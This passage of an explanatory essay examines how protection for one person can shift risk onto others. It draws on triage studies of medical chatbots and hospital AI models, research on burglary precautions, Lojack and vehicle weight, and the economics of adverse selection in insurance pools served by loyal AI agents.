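In each of the resulting 960 responses, ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department at once. Three doctors had settled on a single right answer for half of the descriptions. For those descriptions, ChatGPT Health's advice was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses about emergencies (52%) and too urgent in 83 of 128 responses about patients who could have stayed at home (65%).

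ChatGPT Health tended to choose the middle of the urgency scale, whereas an adviser that played safe would seldom miss an emergency. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that its training data contained too few extreme cases. When the doctors would have accepted either a visit within 48 hours or a trip to the emergency department, it chose the less urgent option 73% of the time. The researchers did not vary the patient's attitude to risk, so the test gives no evidence that adapting a chatbot to cautious patients caused any of the over-triage.

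The over-triage would also have lengthened a different queue from the one in the examples, because ChatGPT Health sent most of the over-triaged patients to a scheduled appointment and none to an emergency department. Much of the over-triage seems to come from missing information. The rate for these patients was 95% when the description gave only symptoms and 34% when it included test results. For example, when ChatGPT Health had only the symptoms of a patient with a three-day sore throat, it over-triaged him in 13 of 16 responses, mostly so that someone could check for a bacterial infection. When the description included a negative test for bacterial infection, it told him to stay at home every time.

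The 52% figure for emergencies is less reliable than it looks because it rests on four descriptions of two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 other responses about strokes, meningitis and other textbook emergencies. One referee noted in the published *Peer Review File* that changing the patient's race, sex and circumstances had made little difference to the answers, so the 960 responses were not 960 separate tests.

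OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study did not reflect how health conversations usually unfold and gave a misleading picture of real performance. The company also argued, according to Medical Economics, that it built the chatbot for conversations in which patients can answer follow-up questions.

A later retest gives that objection some support. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 descriptions to six leading models, though not to ChatGPT Health itself. They varied how the patient wrote and how the model had to answer. These were the results for the four emergency descriptions:

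| Patient's message | Model's answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Everyday language | Free prose | 50% |
| Everyday language | One letter only | 21% |

Every prose answer scored as under-triage was categorized as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Most of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day and explained when to go straight to an emergency department. The doctor who checked a sample of the answers disagreed with the original study that the asthma patient needed emergency care at once. However, the models wrote new answers for each format, so the advice itself may have changed along with the scoring.

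The retest also shows a way for an adviser to protect a patient without sending everyone to hospital. In about 60% of the prose answers, the advice to go depended on a further fact, such as a high blood sugar reading. A patient who can check this at home learns more about her risk before she joins a queue. A test that scores only the first reply misses this benefit because the patient can't report what she found.

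Newer chatbots have missed fewer emergencies, though on different questions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2026 test of three chatbots on 150 questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash 9.3% and Grok 4.1 13.3%. On the 50 most dangerous questions, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. The researchers turned off memory and personalisation where they could, so the results do not show how a chatbot would treat someone it knew to be cautious.

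### When the system ranks everyone

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test. Seven models from 2025 used the records of 39,375 visits to an emergency department in Thessaloniki to rate each visit on a five-level scale, and the researchers compared these ratings with the ones the department's doctors had given at the time. On average, every model over-triaged, by between 0.15 of a level (GPT-5 Instant) and 0.74 (Grok 4.0). DeepSeek v3.1 came closest to the doctors and gave the same rating 59% of the time.

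A triage model that rated every patient one level too urgent would do little harm, because the order of the queue would hardly change, except that patients on the second level would join those at the top. Some patients wait longer when the model raises only others. This happened in Thessaloniki, where an average shift of less than one level means that many patients did not move up at all.

Describing a whole system as cautious or bold can mislead, because a model can be cautious when it rates urgency but not when it predicts admission. Nedos and colleagues asked the models to predict which patients would need a hospital bed. GPT-5 Instant, which rated patients as slightly too urgent on average, identified fewer than a quarter of those whom the doctors had admitted. Qwen 3 identified about 79% of them, but it also predicted that about 43% of the patients whom the doctors had sent home would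 need a bed.

The doctors' ratings are only a benchmark, and people disagree about urgency too. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared ratings for sick children and found that nurses matched the physicians in 53.1% of cases and ChatGPT 4o in 76.1%.

For a system with fixed skill and information, lowering the threshold for an urgent rating catches more real emergencies but also raises more false alarms. However, a tool that over-triages often isn't necessarily safe for the patient using it. Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, tested two triage tools for patients on 10,030 emergency cases. One over-triaged 29% of cases and under-triaged 13%. The other, which combined a language model with fixed rules, over-triaged 27% and under-triaged 30%.

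Better information can reduce over-triage without increasing under-triage. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, tested DeepSeek-V3 on 236 real cases from a Hong Kong hospital. Using the triage notes alone, it over-triaged 28.8% of patients. When it could also look up the local triage guidelines and similar past cases, that fell to 12.7%, and under-triage stayed low, at 1.7% before and 1.3% after. The sample is small and comes from one hospital, but the result suggests that a hospital can sometimes shorten other patients' waits without putting anyone at greater risk.

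### Speeding up one disease and delaying another

A ranking system can also look excellent if you measure only the patients it is meant to help. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 87 devices that check medical images for signs of a disease and move suspicious ones to the front of the queue. Most look for a single condition. Mastrianni and colleagues, who work at the FDA, modeled what happens to the other patients in the queue.

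In the simplest case, one radiologist reads brain scans, takes 30 minutes over each and is busy about 80% of the time. A device checks the scans for strokes caused by a blocked large artery. Other patients have a subdural haemorrhage (bleeding between the brain and the skull), which no device checks for. When the device works well, patients with a blocked artery get their results sooner and patients with bleeding wait longer.

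The researchers then made the device increasingly sensitive, so that it caught more strokes but raised more false alarms. The time saved for stroke patients peaked when the device wrongly flagged about 20% of the scans that showed no blocked artery. At that point, patients with bleeding waited up to about 15 minutes longer than they would have without the device. As the false alarm rate rose further, their extra wait grew to about 50 minutes, and stroke patients saved less time because they were queuing behind the false alarms. This further increase in caution on behalf of stroke patients made both groups wait longer, and the time went to people whose scans the device had flagged by mistake. The average cleared device for this kind of stroke has a false alarm rate of about 9%, well below the 20% at which the time saved peaked.

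Adding a second device to detect subdural bleeding helps patients with that condition and barely slows the stroke patients. But when Mastrianni and colleagues added a third group, with bleeding on the surface of the brain and no device to detect it, that group waited much longer. They had ranked this condition as more urgent than subdural bleeding for the demonstration, so the two devices together were delaying more urgent cases to speed up less urgent ones, even though each device would still pass a test limited to its own disease.

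These results come from theory and simulation. Data from a real clinic supported an earlier version of the model with one device and one disease, but nobody has yet confirmed the version with several.

### From longer waits to worse outcomes

Heerschap and colleagues report that research has associated crowding in emergency departments with higher mortality and poorer care. Wong and Wong write that over-triage diverts staff and equipment to people who are less ill and can make crowding worse. A false alarm for one patient could therefore plausibly contribute to the death of another.

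It is hard to measure how many deaths false alarms cause by crowding emergency departments, though. A bad flu season can both fill a department and raise the number of deaths, so an association between crowding and deaths doesn't show how many deaths the crowding caused. Crowding also has several causes. Some patients wait for hours in the department because the wards have no free beds. Someone who came on a false alarm usually doesn't add to that shortage, because she goes home without needing a bed, but she does take up the time of nurses, doctors and scanners. None of the triage studies described here measured how a chatbot's false alarms affected the health of the people who waited behind those patients, so the number of resulting deaths is unknown.

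Good advice can also keep people out of the queue. Heerschap and colleagues note that health anxiety, often made worse by searching for symptoms online, drives people to emergency departments with minor complaints. They suggest that symptom checkers could calm some of these people and cut avoidable visits, though this has not yet been shown. In the first queue example, an adviser that persuaded one needless visitor an hour to stay at home would save the other eight patients 240 minutes. Whether advisers lengthen or shorten waits overall therefore depends on what their users would have done without them, which tests on written cases cannot measure.

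Even an adviser that follows a very cautious patient's attitude to risk might reduce her visits. Suppose she goes in whenever she thinks the chance of an emergency is above 0.5%, and she believes her headache has a 5% chance of being one. If the true chance is 0.1% and the adviser convinces her of that, she will stay at home even though she is just as cautious as before.

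## Does protecting one person remove a danger or move it?

A false alarm in an emergency department takes up other people's time. Someone who guards against thieves or car crashes may shift the danger itself to somebody else, and economists have measured how often this happens.

Economists call a precaution self-protection if it makes a loss less likely, as a lock does, and self-insurance if it makes the loss smaller, as a fire extinguisher does. Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, credit Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker with first distinguishing both from ordinary insurance, in 1972. The terms describe only the effect on the person who takes the precaution. Window bars and a lamp that lights the whole street might protect her equally well, but only the lamp also protects her neighbours.

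### Bars and safes

In Shavell's model of burglary, precautions can divert thieves to other houses, but they can also reduce what a thief takes once inside (the theft reduction effect) and reduce burglary overall by making it less profitable (the deterrence effect). Deterrence requires many households to take precautions, because one family's safe makes no noticeable difference to what burglars earn.

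Suppose each house in a town has a 10% chance a year of a burglary that costs 1,000, so the expected loss is 100 a year. A hidden safe costs 60 a year and halves what a burglar can take. A household that buys one saves 10% × 500 = 50 a year on average, so a risk-neutral household won't buy one. But if every household bought a safe, burglars would earn half as much per house, and half the burglaries might stop. Each household would then lose 5% × 500 = 25 a year on average and pay 60 for the safe, a total of 85 instead of 100.

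Suppose that window bars also cost 60 a year, and that they cut the chance of a burglary from 10% to 2% for the only house that has them. That saves the household 80, so it buys them. The neighbours have the same reason to buy bars, and once every house has them, no house diverts burglars to another. If the bars then prevent only 30% of the town's burglaries, each household still loses 70 on average and pays 60, a total of 130. Nobody wants to be the first to take the bars down, because burglars would target the one house without them.

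Shavell's general results follow this pattern. Households acting separately buy fewer hidden precautions than would be best for them as a group, and they may buy too many or too few visible ones. Shavell assumes that every household is risk-neutral, but a cautious one might pay 60 for the safe even though the safe saves only 50 on average. If enough households did so, burglary would fall for everyone.

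### The same tracking device, hidden and advertised

Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden inside a car. When the owner reports the car stolen, the police switch the transmitter on remotely and follow its signal. Thieves can't see which cars have one, so it does not lower the owner's chance of a theft, but it does make a theft less costly. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of research by Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt, puts the average loss at about $1,000 with the device and $4,000 without it.

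The device also makes stealing any car riskier. Suppose that 3% of cars carry a transmitter and that a gang breaks up 50 stolen cars a year for parts. The chance that at least one of these cars leads the police to the gang's workshop is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%.

In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998), Ayres and Levitt found that every three Lojack devices in central cities prevented about one car theft a year. Rates of other crimes hardly changed when Lojack arrived, so a general fall in crime is unlikely to explain the result. They estimate that in high-crime areas the social benefit of an extra device was up to 15 times its social cost. The owner and her insurer together received less than 10% of the total benefit. An agent that counts only its principal's share will often turn down a device that is well worth buying for the city as a whole.

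In Mexico, the same device shifted some thefts onto other people. Ford fitted it free to certain models in four states, and its dealers advertised which models had it. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records to compare thefts before and after. The protected cars' risk of theft fell by 48%, which meant about 119 fewer thefts a year. Thefts of the same models in other states rose by about 22 a year. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear sign that thieves switched to other models, probably because many wanted parts for particular cars.

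On these estimates, total thefts fell by about 97 a year. Most of the danger therefore disappeared, but about a fifth of it moved to people who had paid the same price for the same model but lived in a state where Ford did not fit the device.

An American car owner with a hidden transmitter could lower her own risk further by advertising it with a window sticker. An agent told to minimise her chance of theft would recommend the sticker. But if every owner with a transmitter displayed a sticker, thieves could avoid those cars and safely steal the rest.

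### Heavier cars

Buying a heavier car is the best-measured case of a precaution that can endanger others more than it protects the buyer. Much of the reason is physics. Suppose two cars, each travelling at 30 miles an hour, collide head-on and stick together. If they weigh the same, each one's speed changes by 30 miles an hour, whether both are light or both are heavy. If one weighs 4,000 pounds and the other 3,000, the heavier car's speed changes by about 26 miles an hour and the lighter car's by about 34, and the larger sudden change is more dangerous to the people inside.

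In *Pounds that Kill*, Anderson and Auffhammer (2014) studied more than ten million American accident reports and found that being hit by a car 1,000 pounds heavier makes a death in the struck car 40 to 50% more likely. The heavier car's occupants gain about as much safety as the struck car's occupants lose. Collisions between two heavy vehicles were no safer on average than collisions between two light ones, as the physics suggests.

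Aggressive drivers may prefer heavy cars, which would make weight look more dangerous than it is. Anderson and Auffhammer checked for this by using differences in weight that had little to do with the choice of car, such as the number of people in it, and found similar results.

*The "Arms Race" on American Roads* (White, 2004) found a much worse trade-off for light trucks, a category that includes pickups and sport utility vehicles (SUVs). For each fatal crash that the occupants of large vehicles avoided, at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involved other people. An earlier draft (White, 2002) had put the ratio at about 2.5, so the figure depends a good deal on the method. Part of the gap between White's result and Anderson and Auffhammer's even trade-off is probably because White included pedestrians and cyclists, who can't protect themselves with a heavier vehicle. Light trucks of the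 1990s also tended to ride up over the bonnets of cars, which made them more dangerous than their weight alone would.

Carmakers have since lowered that danger by redesigning the front ends of SUVs and pickups. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers set up, looked at crashes from 2017 to 2022 between vehicles up to four years old. IIHS's *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* (2025) gives the change in drivers' deaths that goes with an extra 500 pounds, for every million vehicles on the road for a year:

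| Vehicle that gains 500 pounds | Deaths of its own drivers | Deaths of drivers in cars it collides with |
|---|---|---|
| Car under 4,000 pounds | 17 fewer | Up to 1 more |
| SUV under 4,000 pounds | 13 fewer | 1 more |
| Pickup under 4,000 pounds | Under 1 fewer | 4 more |
| Car over 4,000 pounds | 2 more | 2 more |
| SUV over 4,000 pounds | Under 1 more | 2 more |
| Pickup over 4,000 pounds | Under 1 fewer | 7 more |

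On these figures, extra weight in a small car mostly removes danger, while extra weight in a large pickup endangers other people and gives the driver almost no extra protection. The figures compare vehicles already on the road, so differences in who drives them and how far may explain some of this result.

Batteries make electric cars about 20% heavier than similar petrol cars. Lin, Tang and van Ommeren (2026), in *Electric vehicles reduce driver injury severity*, studied more than 300,000 two-vehicle collisions in California. Driving an electric car lowered the driver's risk of serious injury or death in a collision by 18% and raised the other driver's by 13%. Weight explained almost all of both effects.

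In every 10,000 such collisions, that means about 20 fewer serious injuries or deaths among the drivers of electric cars and 14 more among the drivers of the other cars. Deaths alone show a net increase, with about 4 fewer among the drivers of electric cars and 9 more among the other drivers, though the estimates are too imprecise to be sure of the difference. Lin and colleagues calculate that the harm to other drivers cancels about a third of the climate benefit of electric cars, so switching to them is still worthwhile overall.

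### Two loyal advisers

Suppose Ann and Ben share a road, and each has an adviser who cares only about that person's safety. The numbers below are made-up risks of death, in chances per 100,000.

| Cars | Ann's risk | Ben's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both light | 10 | 10 |
| Ann's heavy, Ben's light | 6 | 16 |
| Ann's light, Ben's heavy | 16 | 6 |
| Both heavy | 12 | 12 |

Choosing a heavy car over a light one lowers Ann's risk from 10 to 6 if Ben has a light car, and from 16 to 12 if he has a heavy one. Her adviser therefore recommends the heavy car whatever Ben does, and Ben's adviser reasons the same way. Both buy heavy cars and each ends up with a risk of 12, when both would have had 10 with light cars.

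Anderson and Auffhammer's results suggest that the last row should be closer to 10 each. Ann and Ben would then be as safe as when they started, but they would have paid for bigger cars and more fuel. If heavy cars protected people well enough to make the last row 8 each, both would gain. The advisers recommend heavy cars in all of these cases because any figure below 16 is better than the 16 faced by the only person in a light car, so their agreement is not evidence that heavier cars make the roads safer.

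As more drivers choose heavy vehicles, the total danger can rise and then fall. White's draft gives the example of a town with ten crashes a year. A crash costs $15 if both vehicles are light, $10 if both are heavy and $25 if they differ. Crashes cost $150 a year when every vehicle is light, $190 when 40% are heavy and $100 when all are heavy. On these assumptions, crashes cost more than they did at the start until 80% of vehicles are heavy. A real town would also have pedestrians and cyclists, who would never benefit from the change.

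The law does little to correct the advisers' calculation. As Anderson and Auffhammer explained in a 2011 draft, drivers are liable only if they were negligent, and few have enough money to pay for a death. In 44 states, the minimum insurance for injuring another person was $25,000 or less, while the US government valued a life at $5.8 million.

Giving car buyers better information could make the problem worse. American crash tests drive a car into a fixed barrier, which simulates a collision with a car of the same weight, so safety ratings leave out the advantage of a heavier car. *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?* (Duong and Scott, 2025) uses sales and crash records from Texas to estimate what would happen if IIHS's safety awards included that advantage. If the average car became 100 pounds heavier, buyers would respond by choosing cars about 7 pounds heavier,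 and the immediate cost in other people's deaths could reach $215 million. Buyers would respond to that 7-pound increase by adding only another half a pound, so this response alone would not make cars grow without limit. Duong and Scott also point out that there is very little evidence of a vehicle arms race in practice.

A personal shopping agent would probably supply the information that the ratings omit, because that information directly affects the buyer's safety. If the IIHS figures are right, a well-informed agent would at least stop recommending extra weight at about 4,000 pounds. But Sam Monfort, the IIHS study's lead author, says there is nothing special about 4,000 pounds except that it is the average. If agents persuaded everyone with a small car to buy one of average weight, the average would rise, and so might the weight they recommended next.

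### Ethics settings in automated cars

A buyer chooses a car's weight once, but an automated car keeps making decisions about risk as it drives, such as how much room to leave a cyclist. Some philosophers and lawyers have proposed letting owners adjust these decisions to fit their own moral views. Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* sets out two arguments for such personal ethics settings. One is that imposing a single setting on everyone would be paternalistic. The other is that companies and governments should not settle these trade-offs for everybody, because reasonable people disagree about them.

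Thoma responds to the first argument by saying that a rule is paternalistic only if the choice was rightfully the person's own. An owner may have a good claim to decide how much danger she accepts for herself, but it is much less clear that she may decide how much danger a cyclist faces. Disagreement between the two doesn't justify letting her decide either, since a personal setting gives the cyclist no say.

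Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue for a mandatory setting on grounds that even self-interested owners could accept. As Thoma explains it, each owner may choose a selfish setting even though all of them would prefer that everyone chose a more altruistic one. Ann and Ben face the same problem, with the light car in place of the altruistic setting. A mandatory altruistic setting would give owners the outcome they all prefer, which none of them can reach alone.

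Surveys that Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan published in 2016 suggest that people are tempted to protect themselves at others' expense. Respondents approved of self-driving cars that protect the most people, but wanted their own car to put their own safety first. They were judging imagined cars, and might behave differently when buying a real one.

Gogoll and Müller's argument works best when everyone is about equally likely to be inside the car and outside it. Someone who drives everywhere and rarely walks might be safer if all cars had selfish settings, at least where the people in danger are pedestrians. For her, a mandatory altruistic setting is a real sacrifice, and it must be justified by the pedestrians' safety rather than her own interest. A strict rule could also do harm if it discouraged people from using automated cars that were safer for everyone than human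 drivers.

### Holding the principal's risk fixed

An agent can often avoid this conflict by first deciding how safe its principal should be, then choosing the option that provides that level of safety with the least harm to others. The IIHS figures suggest that a driver's own risk is almost the same in a 4,500-pound pickup as in a 5,000-pound one. The lighter pickup is associated with about 7 fewer deaths a year in other cars per million pickups, so an agent can recommend it without giving the driver's safety a lower priority.

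Suppose an automated car is passing between a lorry and a cyclist. It could make its passenger safer by moving away from the lorry and closer to the cyclist, or by slowing down and waiting for a wider gap. If both protect the passenger equally well, waiting is better for the cyclist and delays the passenger by only a few seconds.

Sometimes the options that harm no one else protect the principal less well. The owner of a tracking device gets extra protection from a sticker in the window that she can't get by keeping the device secret. Comparing the two options then shows how much of her extra safety comes from moving danger to other people, but not whether she should have it.

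The agent also has to add up small effects on many people. If all the burglars deterred by the first barred house in the town go to the 100 other houses instead, each neighbour's chance of a burglary rises from 10% to 10.08%. No neighbour would notice the difference, but together they take on all the danger the household avoided.

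## How can sound individual choices undo an insurance pool?

Someone who cancels her health insurance can raise other people's premiums and leave some of them without cover, because of how insurers set prices. This harm is indirect, unlike the injury that someone who buys a heavier car can cause to a person she hits.

An insurer can't tell exactly what each customer will cost, so it charges the same price to customers who appear equally risky. Those customers form a risk pool, and their average cost sets the price. People who expect to cost less than the average pay for part of the others' cover, and if they leave, the average goes up. In adverse selection, people with higher expected costs buy more cover, which raises its price and drives out people with lower costs. *Selection in Insurance Markets* (Einav and Finkelstein, 2011) traces this view of insurance to George Akerlof's 1970 work,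 in which owners of sound used cars leave their market for much the same reason.

### Three people with loyal agents

Suppose Dora, Emil and Fay buy the same health cover each year from an insurer that makes no profit and has no running costs. Dora expects to claim 1,000, Emil 2,000 and Fay 3,000. They know this about themselves, but the insurer doesn't. All three are equally cautious and would pay up to 400 more than their expected claims, so the cover is worth 1,400 to Dora, 2,400 to Emil and 3,400 to Fay.

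If all three buy the cover, the price is 2,000. Dora then pays 600 more than the cover is worth to her, but she renews every year out of inertia. The total surplus, which is what the cover is worth to all three minus their expected claims, is 1,200.

Then each of them gets a loyal agent. Dora's agent tells her to leave, and the two who remain have an average cost of 2,500. Emil's agent calculates that he would be paying 100 too much and tells him to leave. Fay stays and pays 3,000, the amount she expects to claim.

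| | Gain from the cover with inertia | Gain with loyal agents | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | −600 | 0 | +600 |
| Emil | 400 | 0 | −400 |
| Fay | 1,400 | 400 | −1,000 |
| Total | 1,200 | 400 | −800 |

Part of this is a transfer. Dora had been paying 1,000 towards Fay's claims, and by leaving she keeps that money, which some people would call fair. The other 800 is a loss from which nobody gains, because Dora and Emil have each lost protection that was worth 400 more to them than it cost to provide.

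No agent made a mistake, and Dora's agent did not export risk in the strict sense, because Dora took on more risk herself to save money. But Emil now bears uncertainty that he would gladly have paid 400 to avoid. Fay could have prevented this by paying Dora 700 a year to stay, which would have left both of them better off. In a pool of thousands, though, nobody knows which customers are like Dora, and each customer like Fay would rather someone else paid them to stay.

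### When a pool holds together

Einav and Finkelstein explain the problem with three curves. Line people up by how much they would pay, starting with the highest, and add them to the pool one at a time:

| Person joining | Worth of the cover to that person | That person's expected claims | Average claims of everyone in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 3,400 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Emil | 2,400 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
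| Dora | 1,400 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The second column is the demand curve, the third is marginal cost and the fourth is average cost. Insuring someone does good overall whenever the cover is worth more than that person's own claims, which is true of all three people. But a competitive insurer has to charge the average cost, so the market stops growing once that is higher than the next person would pay, which happens here after Fay.

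A pool can survive even when everyone in it knows their own costs. If Dora, Emil and Fay expected to claim 1,800, 2,000 and 2,200, the cover would be worth 2,200 to Dora, so she would stay at a price of 2,000. With the original costs, she would also stay if everyone were willing to pay at least 1,000 more than their expected claims. If they were willing to pay only 600 more, Dora would leave, but Emil would stay with Fay at a price of 2,500.

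Pools usually break down slowly. Einav and Finkelstein explain that many health insurers base this year's price on last year's average cost, so each departure raises the price only in the following year. They cite a health plan for Harvard University employees that shrank in this way until it collapsed, a process known as a death spiral. A Dutch simulation, *Can premium differentiation counteract adverse selection in the Dutch supplementary health insurance?*, projects that 75% of customers would still have supplementary cover after 25 years if the current trend continued, but only a little over 50% if selection were stronger. Agents that checked every customer's policy each year would remove much of the delay.

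So far the insurer has sold only one policy. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976) studied insurers that also compete on how much of a loss they cover. Healthy people can then get a lower price by accepting less cover, because sicker people are less willing to give up cover.

To see how much cover they have to give up, leave Emil aside and let x be the share of the bills that a policy pays. Suppose that bearing the uncertainty in the rest is as bad as losing 400 × (1 − x)², so that having no cover at all is still 400 worse than having full cover at a fair price. The insurer offers Fay full cover for 3,000 and Dora partial cover for 1,000x. It will lose money on the partial policy if Fay buys it too, so that policy must be no better for Fay than the full one:

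1,000x + 3,000(1 − x) + 400(1 − x)² ≥ 3,000

The largest x that meets this condition is about 0.15. Dora can therefore insure only 15% of her bills at a fair price, which is worth about 108 to her, whereas full cover would have been worth 400. Fay pays 3,000 either way, so she gains nothing from Dora's loss.

### Cautious people who cost less

Suppose there is again a single policy, but Dora is much more cautious than the others and would pay 1,200 above her expected claims. The cover is worth 2,200 to her, so a loyal agent tells her to stay. The other two agents also tell their clients to stay, so the price remains 2,000 and the total surplus is 2,000.

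This works only if the agent knows how cautious Dora is. If it assumes that she is like Emil and cancels her policy, she loses 200, Emil then leaves, and Fay's price rises to 3,000. The total surplus falls to 400. An agent that assumes risk neutrality by default would be especially damaging to pools, because it would drop cover whenever the price was above its principal's expected claims.

Advantageous selection occurs when cautious people buy more insurance and also cost insurers less. Finkelstein and McGarry (2006), in *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information*, looked for it in American long-term care insurance. They used a survey that asked about 5,000 older people, whose average age was 78, to estimate their own chance of moving to a nursing home within five years. The average estimate was 18%, and 16% did move.

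The researchers also rebuilt the forecast that insurers used to set prices. It was more accurate than people's own guesses, but the guesses still added information. Among people with the same forecast, those who put their chance of entering a nursing home 10 percentage points higher were about 0.4 points more likely to enter one and 1 point more likely to have the insurance.

On its own, that would make insured people more expensive to insure than others. Yet they were about 2 percentage points less likely to enter a nursing home, a difference that could be due to chance. Finkelstein and McGarry attribute this to a second group of buyers, who are cautious and healthy. People who had all the recommended flu shots, cancer screenings and similar preventive care were about 5 points more likely to own the insurance, and 5 points less likely to need a nursing home, than people who had none. People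 who always wore a seat belt showed a similar pattern.

When the researchers accounted for everything on the insurers' application forms, the results for health checks shrank to under 2 points and were no longer statistically clear. Some of what looked like caution may therefore have been good health that an insurer could see. Taking precautions is also an imperfect sign of disliking risk. People who had more checks tended to overestimate their chance of entering a nursing home, so some may have bought insurance out of pessimism. An agent that corrected their estimate would give these customers, who are among the cheapest in the pool to insure, a reason to cancel.

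In 2008, David Cutler, Finkelstein and McGarry compared five American insurance markets. People who took more risks in daily life, or fewer precautions, were less likely to hold each kind of insurance, but the effect on insurers' costs differed between markets. Cautious people tend to live longer, so they cost insurers less for life insurance and more for annuities, which pay an income until death. Finkelstein and McGarry also cite evidence that more risk-averse drivers are riskier to insure. If that is right, agents fitted to each driver's risk attitude would make adverse selection worse in car insurance.

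Sometimes low-cost customers buy insurance more because they are good at choosing it than because they are cautious. Einav and Finkelstein describe research on Medigap, private insurance that supplements Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. People with higher cognitive ability were more likely to buy Medigap and had lower medical costs. If everyone had an equally good adviser, this difference in buying would probably shrink, and many of the new buyers would have higher costs.

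The evidence from other health systems is mixed. *Risk selection into supplemental private health insurance in China* found that people in very good health were about 2 points more likely to have private cover than people in poor health, though insurers may have turned away some sicker applicants. The review *Navigating adverse selection and moral hazard in health insurance* found adverse selection in settings as different as employers' plans in rich countries and a small village scheme in India. Tests for adverse selection also share a weakness. If insured people claim more, they may have been sicker to begin with, or insurance may have made them less careful, which economists call moral hazard.

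Advantageous selection can lead to too much insurance. Suppose a cautious woman expects to claim 1,000 and would pay up to 2,600 for cover, while a bolder man expects to claim 2,000 and would pay up to 2,100. Each policy also costs 200 to run. If the premium equals the average cost of 1,700, both buy. But covering the man costs 2,200, which is 100 more than the cover is worth to him. He pays only 1,700 of that, and the woman's premium covers the other 500. His agent is still right to recommend the policy, because he pays 400 less than it is worth to him.

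### When the agent or the insurer can predict the bills

Dora, Emil and Fay knew their expected costs from the start. Suppose instead that each had believed that figure was 2,000 and would have paid 2,400 for cover. All three would have bought it. If agents then read their medical letters and fitness data and privately told each of them what costs to expect, the same chain of departures would begin.

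A buyer's agent can have this effect without better data than the insurer has, if the law or the insurer's own pricing rules stop the insurer from using what it knows. *Navigating adverse selection* concludes that selection occurs on whichever difference between customers the price doesn't reflect. In Australia, Chile and Germany, for example, high-risk people are concentrated in public pools whose premiums do not depend on individual risk.

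Insurers are improving their predictions too. KeAi's *Big data and LASSO improve health insurance risk prediction* (2026) describes research on how new data sources can help a Chinese insurer forecast critical illness claims. If an insurer could predict everyone's costs perfectly, it would charge Dora 1,000, Emil 2,000 and Fay 3,000. All three would buy, and the total surplus would be 1,200 again. But Fay would pay 1,000 more than she did in the old pool, and if she were poor she might not be able to afford the premium.

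A partial improvement can be worse than none. Einav and Finkelstein give an example with three groups:

| Group | Share of population | Expected claims | Would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-cost men | 10% | 20 | 30 |
| Women | 60% | 5 | 20 |
| Low-cost men | 30% | 4 | 7.5 |

If the insurer charges everyone the same price, the average cost is 6.2 and everyone buys. If it can charge men and women differently, women pay 5, and their lower costs no longer bring down the price for men. The average cost for men is 8, which is more than the low-cost men would pay, so they go without cover that was worth nearly twice what it cost to provide.

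An insurer may also learn things about its customers that they don't know themselves. *Inverse selection* (Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez, 2026) models a buyer who knows how healthily he lives but not whether he has a hidden physical vulnerability. The insurer has worked out the correlation between the two from its data. If it offers a different set of policies for each possible correlation, buyers can infer the correlation from the offers. The insurer profits most by revealing the correlation in some cases and hiding it in others by offering a single policy.

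Brunnermeier and colleagues find that the insurer earns much more when buyers fail to draw this inference, so an agent that drew it for them could be valuable. In their model, competition from ordinary insurers without the data makes buyers better off and raises total welfare. Forcing the insurer to publish its statistical findings also helps buyers but lowers total welfare, because once buyers know more about their own risk, the insurer has to limit some buyers' cover to tell buyers apart.

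### Learning the answer before buying cover

*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) shows why insurance may not work best when buyers and insurers both know everything.

In his example, everyone will have 200 units of corn next year if conditions are good and 80 if they are bad, and people can trade claims to either harvest in advance. If one person alone learns that the year will be good, he can trade his claims to bad-year corn, which he knows are worthless, for claims to good-year corn and end up with 333 units. The extra 133 come from the people he traded with. If everyone learns the news, prices adjust at once and each person still has 200 units, so nobody gains.

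Public news can do harm when people would otherwise have shared a risk. Suppose that exactly one person in a group of 100 will get an illness that costs 100,000 to treat, and nobody knows who. Each has an expected loss of 1,000 and would pay 1,400 for insurance. If they insure before the news comes out, each pays 1,000 and is better off by the equivalent of 400, a total gain of 40,000.

Suppose a perfect test tells everybody the result before anyone buys insurance. Ninety-nine people no longer need cover, and the hundredth can buy it only for 100,000. The illness costs no more than before, but everyone who takes the test has a 1% chance of a ruinous bill that no insurer will share. Each of them would have paid up to 400 to hear the result after buying insurance instead. Hirshleifer similarly argues that a cautious community would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until trading was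 over.

Neither the insurer nor its customers know more than the other here, so closing the information gap does not solve the problem. Justin Sydnor, a professor of insurance quoted in the Wisconsin School of Business's *The Crystal Ball Paradox* (2026), worries about the same effect in home insurance. If a model could predict three or six months ahead which houses would burn, the premium for such a house would equal the cost of the fire.

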